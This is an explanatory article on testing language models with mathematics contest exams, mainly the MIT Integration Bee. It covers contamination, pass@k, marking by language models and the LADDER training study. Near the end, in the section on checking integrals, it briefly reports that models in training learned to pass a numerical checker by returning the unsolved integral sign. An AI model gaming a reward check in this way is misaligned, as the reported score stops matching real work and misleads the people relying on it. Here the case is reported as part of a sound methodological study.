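# Mathematics competition exams as tests of language models: the MIT Integration Bee, human comparisons, leaked problems and small samples

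## Why mathematics exams are used to test language models

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and it can answer a question by continuing the text. Researchers measure how well these programs do mathematics by giving them exams written for people, such as university finals, qualifying papers for student contests and the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The exam then serves as a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Readers tend to conclude from a high score that the model reasons mathematically and that it is better than the human contestants. Whether a score supports either conclusion depends largely on the exam.

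### The MIT Integration Bee

Andy Bernoff, then a student of applied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the Integration Bee in 1981, and many other universities have since copied it. Contestants solve integrals under time pressure. An integral is roughly the area under a curve between two limits or, if the problem gives no limits, a function whose derivative is the given function. MIT (2012) explained the appeal on that year's web page for the bee by saying that anyone can differentiate by following rules, but applying those rules in reverse takes skill and some invention.

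The MIT Integration Bee begins with a written qualifier of 20 integrals in 20 minutes (in 2012 it was 25 integrals in the same time). Under the instructions on the 2015 paper (MIT, 2015), each integral earns one point or nothing, and a definite integral needs a simplified answer, but contestants may leave out the arbitrary constant C and the absolute value signs inside logarithms. The top 16 scorers advance to the bee itself. According to *MIT Integration Bee Hosts 44th Annual Competition* (2025), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, that year's 16 first competed in groups of four, with two minutes for each integral. Eight advanced to knockout matches, with three minutes per integral in the quarterfinals, four in the semifinals and five in the final. Contestants work at chalkboards in front of an audience.

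After the competition, the problems and answers go online. One quarterfinal set from MIT shows each integral first on its own and then with its answer. For example, the integral of x⁵e^(−x) from 1 to infinity is 326/e. The Korean mathematics blogger 수학올인 (2023) published worked solutions to the 2012 qualifier in *MIT Integration Bee 2012 해설, 정답 및 풀이 (Qualifier)*, and notes that the public qualifiers go back to 2010 and the public later rounds to 2022. The qualifier is the round that has attracted AI researchers, including the developers of LADDER, a 2025 method for training a language model on easier versions of hard integrals.

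### An integral from the 2026 qualifier

Question 17 of the paper that MIT (2026) set on 20 January 2026 is the integral, over the whole real line, of

f(x) = e^(−x²) / (1 + e^(2x)).

The textbook method is to find a function whose derivative is f and then subtract its value at one end from its value at the other. That gets nowhere here. Even e^(−x²) by itself has no such function among the usual ones (powers, exponentials, logarithms, sines and so on). What does work is to look at f at −x as well as at x. Squaring removes the sign, so the numerator stays the same, and

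f(−x) = e^(−x²) / (1 + e^(−2x)) = e^(−x²) · e^(2x) / (1 + e^(2x)),

where the last step multiplies top and bottom by e^(2x). Adding the two gives

f(x) + f(−x) = e^(−x²) · (1 + e^(2x)) / (1 + e^(2x)) = e^(−x²),

and the awkward denominator has gone. Now, reflecting a curve from left to right does not change the area under it, so f(−x) has the same integral over the whole line as f(x). Twice the integral in the question is therefore the integral of e^(−x²), which is √π, a standard result that a keen contestant knows by heart. The answer is √π/2.

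Contestants have a minute per question on average, and this question needs hardly any calculation. Getting the point depends on quickly seeing that reflection will help, and a contestant who misses this could fill a page without getting any further. Question 13 is similar. Its three terms in powers of sine and cosine are the expansion of cos(5x), so the integral is sin(5x)/5. Not every question depends on this kind of insight. Question 9, the integral of x² sin(x), needs only integration by parts, a rule from any first calculus course, applied twice.

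Question 17 also shows that calling a problem new may mean little. The same argument works if e^(−x²) is replaced by any other function that has the same value at x and −x, and 2x by any function that changes sign between x and −x. The answer is still half the integral of the numerator, as long as that integral is finite. A solver who has seen the method once has in effect seen all of these problems. A published problem so similar to a test problem that its solution carries over is a near-duplicate, and it is easy to write any number of them for question 17. The same idea appears elsewhere in the 2026 paper. In question 1, the values at x and −x cancel, so the integral is 0. In question 20, which has nested squared cosines integrated from 0 to π/2, the values at x and π/2 − x always add up to 1, so the integral is π/4.

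It is possible, too, to get question 17 right for a bad reason. At x = 0 the denominator equals 2. A careless solver who treats it as 2 everywhere also arrives at √π/2, and a marker who has only the answer sheet awards the point. (With e^(x²) in the denominator instead of e^(2x), the same shortcut produces a wrong value.)

### The other contests

The qualifier is a final-answer contest, in which markers look only at the answer. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is another. Strong high-school students in the United States take it after an easier multiple-choice round. It has 15 problems in three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The February session of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), also for high-school students, includes three individual tests of ten short-answer problems each.

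In a proof contest, contestants write out an argument and people mark it. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), whose entrants qualify partly through the AIME, has six problems worth up to seven points each, with nine hours over two days to solve them. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) also has six problems over two days, worth up to seven points each, and more than 100 countries send teams of up to six school students. The Putnam Competition, for undergraduates in North America, has twelve problems in six hours, worth up to ten points each.

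### What evaluators gain, and at what price

Short answers are easy to check. A few lines of code can mark an AIME paper. For an indefinite integral, a program can differentiate the model's answer, whatever form it takes, and compare the result with the original function. Nobody has to read the working, but a marker who skips it can't tell whether there was any, and gives the careless solution of question 17 the same credit as the good one. Short answers can also be guessed. Zero is a reasonable guess for a contest integral with symmetric limits. The Tech reports that both finalists in 2025 boxed 0 as their answer to the last integral, and those answers alone don't show how either finalist reached them.

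Mathematics competitions are also useful because their organisers try to set new problems every year, often with several people checking that the problems have not appeared before. New problems matter more for testing models than for testing people because of contamination, the presence of test problems, their answers or close copies in the data used to train or tune a model. A model trained on a problem and its answer may reproduce the answer without solving the problem. Evaluators can guard against this by using problems released after the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. For example, a model with a cutoff in December 2025 cannot have been trained on MIT's exam paper of 20 January 2026. This protection is temporary, since MIT publishes the answers and the next generation of models may well be trained on them. It also does not cover near-duplicates,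 which can be decades older than the paper.

Human contestants also study old papers. Karthik Vedula, who won in 2025, told The Tech that he had practised on the past ten years of qualifiers and looked at other universities' bees. This was fair because he was learning methods from old problems, and the 2025 paper was still new to him. It is equally fair to train a model on the papers of 2010 to 2024 and test it on a later one. It would be unfair to test that model on the 2012 paper and report the result as though the problems were new.

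Exams also have a known level of difficulty and results from people who were trying their best. An evaluator can therefore compare a model's score with a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same problems, such as the 53 students who took the 2025 qualifier. Making the comparison fair is harder, because integration bee entrants are a small, self-selected group, and these students had 20 minutes and no computer.

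The last attraction of an exam is that it is free, because someone else has already written the problems and worked out the answers. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) lists the lack of benchmark datasets among the difficulties in computer algebra, the branch of computing that deals with exact symbolic calculation, because it makes methods hard to compare. A ready-made exam with an answer sheet is appealing in that situation. However, exams are kept short enough for people to sit and mark, which leaves too few questions to measure a model's accuracy precisely. One question is worth five percentage points on the qualifier and nearly seven on the AIME. An exam also stops separating the best models once they answer almost everything correctly, which is known as saturation.

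Short exams make it more important to report how many attempts a model had. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. A student at the qualifier hands in one answer sheet, so pass@1 is the right figure to compare with a student's score. An early experiment with neural networks showed that the gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be very large.

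### Machine integration before the chatbots

Researchers tested machines on calculus exams before the MIT Integration Bee existed. Slagle (1961), in *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus*, an MIT doctoral thesis supervised by Marvin Minsky, presented a program called SAINT ("symbolic automatic integrator"). It used many of the methods and rules of thumb that students use. Slagle's journal article of the same title reports that SAINT solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT's freshman calculus finals, in an average of two minutes each on an IBM 7090 computer. Slagle put its level at about that of a good college freshman. SAINT had no training data in the modern sense and could not have memorised the exam, although a programmer who knows what an exam contains can write rules to suit it.

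Almost sixty years later, Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, dropped the hand-written rules and treated integration as a kind of translation. They wrote each function as a string of symbols with the operator in front (2 + 3 becomes + 2 3). Then they trained a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies today's language models, to turn the string for a function into the string for its integral. This takes tens of millions of examples, which they produced by three methods. In the forward method, they generated random functions, integrated them with computer algebra software and discarded the failures. In the backward method, they generated random answers and differentiated them, which always works. In the third, they used integration by parts to derive new pairs from existing ones.

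The network's top answer was correct on 98.4% of 500 problems from the backward method. Among commercial programs, Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, Maple solved 67.4% and Matlab solved 65.2%. However, the network's test problems came from the same generator as its training examples. Lample and Charton found that a network trained only on backward examples solved 27.5% of forward problems, even with 50 candidate answers for each, and that one trained only on forward examples solved 17.2% of backward problems. The backward-trained network failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x), which is similar to question 9 on the 2026 qualifier. Training on all three kinds of example raised the score on forward problems to 94.3%. The near-perfect scores therefore seem to have measured the match between training and test problems at least as much as any general ability to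 integrate.

These scores with 50 candidates count a problem as solved if any candidate is right, which is similar to pass@k. Allowing 50 candidates made little difference for integrals from a familiar generator, but for second-order differential equations, which are harder, it raised the score from 43.0% with a single answer to 81.2%. This way of counting is defensible for a working tool, since software can check all 50 candidates and keep a correct one, but a contestant at a chalkboard has no such help.

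Even randomly generated problems can be contaminated. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) cites an analysis that replaced every coefficient in Lample and Charton's expressions with the same symbol to find those that differed only in their numbers. The dataset contained examples so similar that, according to the paper, splitting it may not produce independent training and test sets.

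Researchers soon moved from purpose-built integrators to language models. In *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!*, Noorbakhsh, Sulaiman and colleagues (2021) took a network already trained to translate English into Romanian and trained it further on a million integration examples. It solved 92.2% of backward problems, while Lample and Charton's design, trained on the same million examples, solved 83.4%. On second-order differential equations it solved only 17.9%, against 39.9% for Lample and Charton's design, so pretraining on ordinary language did not help with every kind of problem.

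In all these experiments, the researchers had the mathematical training examples, and anyone who suspected near-duplicates could search for them. Today's chatbots learn from text collected across the web, which outsiders can seldom search. Someone who tests such a model on the 2012 qualifier would need to know whether that text included MIT's answer sheet or the Korean blogger's worked solutions, but usually can't find out.

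## Scoring models on past university papers

The simplest way to test a chatbot on the Integration Bee is to give it past papers and count the right answers. *Could an LLM Qualify for the MIT Integration Bee?* (Gregg, 2025) did this with 300 questions from the 2010 to 2024 qualifiers. Gregg had no research budget and spent $125 running the models, but describes the procedure in enough detail for a reader to see how each step affects the scores.

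### Three hundred qualifier questions

Gregg typed each integral in LaTeX, a notation for typing formulas, and sent it to the model in a fresh conversation, asking for the solution only. In the summer of 2024, eleven configurations of commercial models answered all 300 questions once each. Four were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and seven used OpenAI's GPT models. Two of the GPT configurations had an altered temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, and two could consult a calculus textbook by MIT's Gilbert Strang.

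Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, scored lowest at 19%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33%, GPT-4o 39% and Claude 3 Opus 48%. GPT-4o with a condensed version of the textbook scored highest, but Gregg reports its score as both 53% and 173 out of 300, which is 58%. The count is probably correct, because Gregg also reports an average of 115 right answers per configuration. The eleven scores average about 115 if the top score is 173, but just under 114 if it is 159, which is 53% of 300.

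It is uncertain how much the textbook helped. GPT-4o gained 14 or 19 points with it, depending on which figure is right, and the smaller GPT-4o mini gained 8. However, GPT-4o without the book also scored higher at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9 than at the ordinary setting. OpenAI's default temperature is 1, so the run at 0.9 was nearly a repeat of the ordinary run, yet it scored about 43% instead of 39%. Chance could produce a difference of that size. The gain from the textbook is larger, but each configuration answered each question only once, so nobody knows how much of the gain a second run would reproduce.

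The instruction to give only the solution probably lowered all the scores. A model can build on working it has already written down, but if it has to start with the answer, it must do two rounds of integration by parts, for example, before writing anything. Gregg chose short answers because they cost less and are easier to compare, and suggests that letting the models explore several lines of reasoning might improve the results.

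*LADDER* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 42% on the 2025 MIT Integration Bee qualifier and o1, an OpenAI model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 80%. Both models date from 2024, so even the 80% is a poor guide to what current models can do. Gregg's figures are best read as scores for mid-2024 chatbots that had to answer at once.

### Marking by a language model

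Gregg used Claude 3 Opus, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to give the 3,300 answers their final marks. The marker received each question with the model's answer and MIT's official solution, and returned "C" for correct or "NC" for not correct. Marking takes some mathematics even with the official solution, because a correct answer may be written differently. The integral of sin(2x), for example, can be written as sin²(x) or as −cos(2x)/2. These differ only by the constant 1/2, which makes no difference on the qualifier. A marker that only checked whether the answer matched the official solution as written would reject one of them.

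To see whether the marker could be trusted, Gregg checked 25 randomly chosen marks and found 24 of them right. That sounds reassuring, but 25 is a very small sample. Suppose that the marker was really wrong 10% of the time. The chance of finding no more than one error among 25 marks would then be

0.9²⁵ + 25 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.27,

where the first term is the chance of no errors and the second the chance of exactly one. More than a quarter of such samples would therefore look as good as Gregg's. With an error rate of 20% the chance falls to about 3%. At the usual 95% level, the check excludes only error rates above roughly 20%, so the number of wrong marks among the 3,300 could be anything from a handful to more than 600.

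Marking errors also don't simply cancel out. Suppose again that the marker gets 10% of marks wrong, and that right and wrong answers are equally likely to be mismarked. A model that solves 60% of the problems loses 6 points and gains 4, so it scores 58%. One that solves 12% loses about 1 point and gains almost 9, so it scores 20%. These errors raise weak models' scores and make the gap between the best and worst models look smaller than it is. If the marker is more lenient than strict, every score is too high.

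Claude might also favour its own answers when marking. Gregg argues that it did not, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a below-average 33%. This is weak evidence, since a lenient marker could have given Sonnet 33% when it deserved 25%. Only a person marking a good number of Sonnet's answers could find out whether that happened.

The experiment shows how much the marker depended on the answer sheet. All eleven configurations judged every answer without seeing MIT's solution and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The best judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the final marks 60% of the time. But about 62% of the answers were wrong, so marking every answer wrong would have beaten all eleven. Claude 3 Haiku accepted nearly every answer, including 1,994 of the roughly 2,030 wrong ones, for which its average confidence was 9.4. None of these models could have served as a marker on its own, although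 several could solve a fair share of the problems.

### The claim that GPT-4 could meet MIT's degree requirements

A marker with the answer sheet can distort a model's score more if it also decides when the model may stop trying. The best-known example is *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, a paper that Sarah Zhang, Iddo Drori and colleagues posted in June 2023. They collected 4,550 questions, with solutions, from the problem sets, midterms and final exams of the courses that MIT requires for degrees in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). According to the paper, GPT-3.5 solved a third of them, and GPT-4, with the right prompts, solved every question in a test set that left out questions with images. Journalists and social media users took this to mean that GPT-4 could earn an MIT degree.

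Three MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, read the 288 test questions, which were online, and within days published a rebuttal titled *No, GPT4 can't ace MIT*. They found that about 4% of the questions could not be answered because they depended on material missing from the text, so a perfect score on such a test is a sign of faulty marking.

Some of the prompts also gave away the answer. In one of the methods, GPT-4 was given a few worked examples before the test question, a common technique called few-shot prompting. The researchers chose these examples automatically from the same collection, based on their similarity to the question. Because the collection contained repeated questions and several parts of the same exercise, some examples were almost identical to the test question, and their solutions revealed its answer. This kind of contamination could help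 even a model that had never seen the course material in training.

The most serious fault was in the marking. GPT-4 marked its own answers against the official solutions. If it judged an answer wrong, the system retried the question with a different style of prompt until an answer passed or the prompts ran out. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guesser has a 25% chance of being right on one guess but a 76% chance of being right at least once in five independent guesses. Each retry also gives GPT-4 another chance to pass a wrong answer. If it passes 10% of wrong answers, five wrong answers have a 41% chance of getting the question counted as solved.

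The paper therefore presented a kind of pass@k score, with some leaked answers and an unreliable marker, as if it were a student's exam result. The three students gave GPT-4 the questions without examples or retries and began marking the answers by hand. Of the first 96 answers, about 58% were right, about 32% were wrong, and the rest were either mostly right or responses to invalid questions. That was still a respectable result for a chatbot in 2023, but it would not have made the news. Three MIT professors among the authors publicly distanced themselves from the paper, and the authors withdrew it, saying they had no permission to release the course data.

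### Larger sets of integrals, marked by program

Software can check many of the answers to integrals, so a language model doesn't have to mark them. In *AntiderivBench*, Piotrowski and Yang tested commercial models and smaller open ones on problems from the MIT Integration Bee. They also rewrote the problems to make them harder. As the title suggests, the benchmark consists of indefinite integrals. These are easy to check automatically, but the benchmark leaves out problems such as question 17 of the 2026 qualifier, where the trick depends on the limits of integration.

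*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on the original problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with about four billion parameters. The model made 64 attempts at each problem, each of up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its pass@1 was 52.5% on qualifier problems and 28.8% on later-round problems. With eight attempts, the figures were 80.0% and 57.0%.

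Lai and colleagues did not have to run separate batches of eight attempts to find pass@8. If c of n attempts at a problem are correct, the estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share that contain at least one. For example, a model that solves a problem in 8 of 64 attempts has a pass@1 of 12.5% on it, but a pass@8 of about 68%. A handful of such problems is enough to make an unreliable model look strong.

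The main purpose of the study was to train the model on integrals it had made up itself. One copy of the model, the setter, wrote integrals together with their answers. SymPy, a computer algebra program, differentiated each answer and discarded the pair if the result did not match the function being integrated. The setter earned more reward the less often a second copy, the solver, solved the remaining problems. After the solver had trained on them, its pass@1 rose to 69.4% on the qualifier problems and 45.4% on the later rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without invented problems, had already raised the qualifier figure to 66.5%.

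On the qualifier problems, pass@8 rose much less, from 80.0% to 83.1%. The training therefore seems mostly to have taught the model to solve on the first attempt problems it could previously solve only once in several attempts. On the later rounds, pass@8 rose from 57.0% to 66.5%, so the model also began to solve problems there that it had usually failed to solve in eight attempts.

The untrained model's 52.5% is higher than the 39% that Gregg found for GPT-4o, a far larger model, but any of several differences could explain the gap. The small model had only indefinite integrals to solve, it could write out its working, and software instead of Claude marked its answers. It is also a later model, and its makers may have trained it on more mathematics. Scores on "the Integration Bee" from two studies can't safely be compared unless the questions, instructions and marking are the same.

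*INTEGRALBENCH* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 317 definite integrals from a graduate-level textbook and three series of integration contests. Many are much harder than those in the qualifier. One has the answer −(π/16)·Li₂(−4), or about 0.465337, where Li₂ is the dilogarithm, a function that most calculus students never meet. Each model had to give both a formula and a decimal within a millionth of the true value, which makes a lucky guess practically impossible.

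Nine models attempted each problem three times. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved at least once and the percentage it solved all three times.

| Model | Number right at least once | Number right all three times | Formula right at least once | Formula right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 50.2 | 28.7 | 56.2 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4 | 30.0 | 53.6 | 37.9 |
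| Doubao 1.5 thinking pro | 45.4 | 30.6 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 44.5 | 30.3 | 49.2 | 36.9 |
| o3-mini | 35.6 | 25.6 | 43.4 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.4 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.8 | 18.9 | 47.0 | 26.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24.6 | 14.5 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 22.4 | 13.9 | 28.7 | 17.4 |

Tang and colleagues name Qwen3-235B-A22B as the best model. It ranks first when at least one of three numerical answers must be right, but fourth, behind Doubao, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, when all three must be right. The differences among these four models are small, but the choice of measure can decide which one ranks first. Pass@1 lies between these two scores, so for Qwen3 it could be anywhere from 28.7% to 50.2%.

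The columns for formulas are harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about how formulas were checked. Another language model, DeepSeek, writes a short program that calculates the formula's value. According to the paper's main description, this value is then compared with the number that the tested model gave. If so, a model could get credit for a wrong formula as long as its number was wrong in the same way, and such cases would explain why GPT-4.1 scored 20 points higher on formulas than on numbers. Wording elsewhere in the paper suggests that the program's result is compared with the true value instead. In that case, GPT-4.1 often found the right formula but made mistakes calculating the decimals, which seems more likely for a model doing arithmetic without running code. Until this is settled, the columns for numbers are safer to use.

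Tang and colleagues had experts rate each problem from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The models solved nearly all the problems rated 1 or 2 and often almost none of those rated 4 or 5, so the overall score depends heavily on how many of each were chosen. Some selection rules were purely practical, such as excluding problems longer than one line because they were awkward to scan. Some failures also had little to do with calculus, because a model sometimes reached its output limit before giving an answer. A score of 50% therefore applies only to these 317 problems under these rules and does not show that the model can solve half of all definite integrals.

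In *Generate, Verify, Refine*, Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, such as GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4, on a larger collection of problems. They assembled about 1,500 hard integrals, including some from IntegralBench and the MIT Integration Bee. They describe these leading models as already strong on the first attempt. When an answer failed a check by computer algebra software, the model could try again with feedback, or rewrite the integral in a different form and solve that.

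One example is the integral of x⁷cos(x⁴). The model's first answer is x⁴sin(x⁴)/4. Its derivative is x⁷cos(x⁴) + x³sin(x⁴), and the software rejects it because of the extra term x³sin(x⁴). On the second attempt, the model adds cos(x⁴)/4, whose derivative cancels that term, and the software accepts the answer.

This resembles the retrying in the MIT curriculum paper, but the software checks each answer by comparing its derivative with the question. It needs no answer sheet, so it would also work on an integral that nobody had solved before. A contestant with time to spare can check an answer in the same way. The final score does describe a model working together with software, so it should not be compared directly with a contestant's score, and Belyy and colleagues sensibly report first attempts separately. They estimate that a hundred first attempts cost about $56 with GPT-5.5 Pro and less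 than $2 with DeepSeek V4, and that the full procedure with GPT-5.5 Pro costs about $170, more than Gregg spent on the entire earlier study.

### Whether the problems were new

All these studies used problems that were already in print or online. The Integration Bee problems were also available outside MIT's answer sheets. In March 2023, more than a year before Gregg's experiment, Abbasi (2023) announced in *fyi, MIT Integration Bee problems added to CAS integration tests* that the problems were now part of a public test of computer algebra systems, along with each system's results.

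Published answers are less of a problem when interpreting a low score than a high one. A model can't necessarily recall answers that were in its training data, and Claude 3 Opus missed more than half of Gregg's questions even though most of the papers had been online for years. If leaked answers can only help, its 48% is roughly the most it would have scored on new questions of the same difficulty under the same instructions. If a model scored 95% on the same papers, a reader couldn't tell from the score alone whether it was excellent at integration or had learned the answers.

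IntegralBench has a similar weakness. For some of its problems, Tang and colleagues took a general formula from the source and replaced its free parameter with a particular number. The resulting integral may be new, but a model that has memorized the formula only has to substitute the number. These problems are near-duplicates, like the many possible versions of question 17.

A shared set of unpublished problems would help, but symbolic integration lacks even an agreed set of published ones. Shafiq and colleagues note, however, that the developers of Rubi, a rule-based integration program, have produced more than 72,000 test problems. To find out whether a model has merely remembered the Integration Bee, researchers have to compare its scores on papers from before and after its training cutoff. Gregg recorded the year of every question, so this comparison is possible in principle. For GPT-4o,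 whose training data originally ended in October 2023, only the 20 questions in the 2024 paper would count as new.

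## A training experiment on the Integration Bee

Old qualifiers can be used to train models as well as test them. In *LADDER*, posted in March 2025, Toby Simonds and Akira Yoshiyama of the AI lab Tufa Labs had a small language model write thousands of integrals based on the 2010 to 2024 qualifiers. Training on these integrals raised the model's score on the 2025 qualifier from 50% to 73%. After more training on altered versions of the 2025 questions it had failed, its reported score was 90%, against 80% for OpenAI's o1. The 73% is fairly easy to interpret because human contestants also study old exams, but no exam would allow the extra training that produced the 90%.

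### Why the model needed easier problems

Simonds and Yoshiyama used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program rewards the right answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. In their version, called group relative policy optimization, the model writes several answers to each problem. Answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

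Suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that two answers out of eight are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the two right ones more likely and answers like the other six less likely. (A smaller reward for format and a penalty for straying too far from the original model complicate this slightly.)

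If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, so a weak model gains nothing from attempting hard integrals. It needs problems that it can solve some of the time. LADDER ("Learning through Autonomous Difficulty-Driven Example Recursion") produces them from problems that the model can't solve.

The model first lists ways to change an integral, such as lowering an exponent, simplifying a denominator or putting one function inside another, and sorts them by their effect on difficulty. It is then given an integral and three to five of these changes to use, and asked for ten variants. Each variant can have its own variants, forming a tree of problems that should get easier at each level. Because the model kept writing nearly the same integral, Simonds and Yoshiyama changed the temperature between prompts and told the model to think like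 Euler or Gauss, which produced more variety.

The paper illustrates the tree with this sequence:

(x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) → x²/(x⁴ + 1) → 1/(x² + 1) → 1/x².

It is an odd choice because the first and third functions are equal, and the second, supposedly easier than the first, is much harder than either. The first denominator is (x² + 1)², so the first function simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), whose integral is arctan(x). Integrating the second function requires splitting x⁴ + 1 into two quadratics containing √2 and then using partial fractions.

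Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than intended. In their preliminary experiment, a symbolic integrator could not solve about 8% of them within five seconds. Such variants waste computing time but do little harm to the training, since the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. More importantly, the sequence shows that training and test problems could overlap undetected, because a search for identical formulas would miss that the first and third functions are the same.

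The preliminary experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, a model from Meta with three billion parameters, and 110 indefinite integrals from university courses and GPT-4o. The model trained on about 500 variants of each of ten integrals and was tested on the other hundred. Its score rose from 1% to 82%. When it trained on the ten original problems alone, its score never rose above 3% and soon fell to zero, which is good evidence that the easier variants were needed. The starting score of 1% is less informative, because Simonds and Yoshiyama had chosen problems that GPT-4o could solve and Llama could not.

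### The score on the 2025 qualifier

For the Integration Bee, they started from a stronger model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. They generated 9,000 variants of integrals from the 2010 to 2024 qualifiers, prompting for 70% to be easier than the original integral and 30% to be equally hard. They limited the trees to two levels because variants at the third level had become trivial.

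The table shows the scores on the 2025 qualifier, including two that counted more than one attempt.

| System | Score (%) | What counted as solving a question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 32 | One attempt, average of three runs |
| GPT-4o | 42 | One attempt, average of three runs |
| Qwen before LADDER | 50 | One attempt, average of three runs |
| Qwen after LADDER | 73 | One attempt, average of three runs |
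| o1 | 80 | One attempt, average of three runs |
| Qwen after LADDER, pass@100 | 80 | A correct answer in any of 100 attempts |
| Qwen after LADDER and test-time training | 90 | A correct answer at any point in the extra training |

A score of 73% isn't possible in a single run on 20 questions, but 44 correct answers over three runs would give it. Training added between four and five correct answers per run, but the trained model still finished one or two questions behind o1. The paper also calls 73% a qualifying score for a human contestant.

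The 2025 problems were probably new to the trained model. DeepSeek released the starting model in January 2025, so its training data is very unlikely to have included that year's exam. Simonds and Yoshiyama also checked that none of the 2025 questions appeared among the variants, though the variants may still have included near-duplicates.

A subtler problem is that they chose the 70/30 mix after trying others, and the paper mentions no separate set of questions for making that choice. If they compared the mixes by their scores on the 2025 qualifier, they picked the one that happened to suit that exam, and 73% slightly overstates the model's ability.

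It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the variants. Simonds and Yoshiyama ran a comparison without variants for Llama, but they report none for the larger model, Qwen. The Llama result shows that easier variants can make training work for a model that solves almost nothing, but Qwen could already solve half the exam, so it could have learned something from the old qualifiers alone. Most of the gain that Lai and colleagues reported on the qualifier came from ordinary reinforcement learning, without invented problems.

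Simonds and Yoshiyama tested the trained model only on integrals. The model, which has seven billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-4o on this exam after training for it, but GPT-4o had no such training. The result shows that training can improve a model's score on the exam, and it is not a good basis for ranking the two models' general mathematical ability.

### Checking an integral without an answer sheet

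The 9,000 variants came without answers, so the program that assigned rewards checked each proposed integral directly, which is easier than finding one. If F is a correct integral of f, then F(b) − F(a) equals the area under f between a and b. The program picked five random points between −10 and 10, took an interval of length 0.1 around each, and calculated the area numerically. An answer passed if F(b) − F(a) came within 1% of the area on all five intervals.

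The checker drew a new point if the function approached infinity near the old one. If a calculation took longer than two seconds, it tried other points, up to three times, before giving up on the answer.

Early in the project, models learned to get past the checker by returning the integral sign itself. The paper doesn't explain why this worked, but presumably the software evaluated the unsolved integral numerically and its value matched that of the question. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject these and other degenerate answers.

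Their checker could also go wrong on an honest answer. Question 5 on MIT's 2026 qualifier is the integral of

1 / (√(x+1) − √(x−1)).

Multiplying top and bottom by √(x+1) + √(x−1) turns the denominator into (x+1) − (x−1) = 2. What remains is (√(x+1) + √(x−1))/2, and its integral is

((x+1)^(3/2) + (x−1)^(3/2)) / 3.

All this makes sense in real numbers only when x is at least 1, since √(x−1) is otherwise the root of a negative number. The checker, however, draws its points from −10 to 10. An interval around a random point lies entirely above 1 only if the point is above 1.05, which has a probability of 8.95/20, or about 45%. The chance that all five intervals do so is

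0.4475⁵ ≈ 0.018.

A checker that used only real numbers and failed an answer at the first undefined value would therefore reject MIT's own answer about 98% of the time. Drawing another point whenever a value is undefined would avoid this. The paper's checker drew another point after rapid changes in value or numerical overflow (numbers too large for the computer). The square root of a negative number causes neither, so whether the checker handled such cases would depend on details of the code that the paper doesn't give.

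Complex numbers, which include the roots of negative numbers, solve only part of the problem. With the usual convention for complex roots, MIT's answer passes at every point. But a contestant could just as well factor the sum of two cubes and write

(√(x+1) + √(x−1)) · (2x − √(x²−1)) / 3.

For x ≥ 1 this is the same function, because √(x+1)·√(x−1) = √(x²−1). Below −1, the two sides of that equation have opposite signs, so the factored answer no longer matches the question. At least one of five random points falls in that region about 95% of the time, so the checker would usually reject a correct answer because of its values where the original question is not defined over the real numbers.

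Question 5 is not unusual. Of the 11 indefinite integrals on the 2026 paper, four are real on only part of the range from −10 to 10, including question 19, whose triple logarithm requires x to be greater than e. Question 2, the integral of e^(2026e^x + x), has a different problem, because its values overflow ordinary computer arithmetic once x is above about −1, which is more than half the range. The checker was designed for this case and would draw again.

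Wrong answers can also pass. The function x²/2 is a correct integral of |x| only for positive x, but it passes whenever all five points are positive, about once in 32 checks. An occasional undeserved reward is tolerable during training, but wrong answers that pass matter much more if a model can retry until an answer passes, as GPT-4 could in the MIT curriculum paper.

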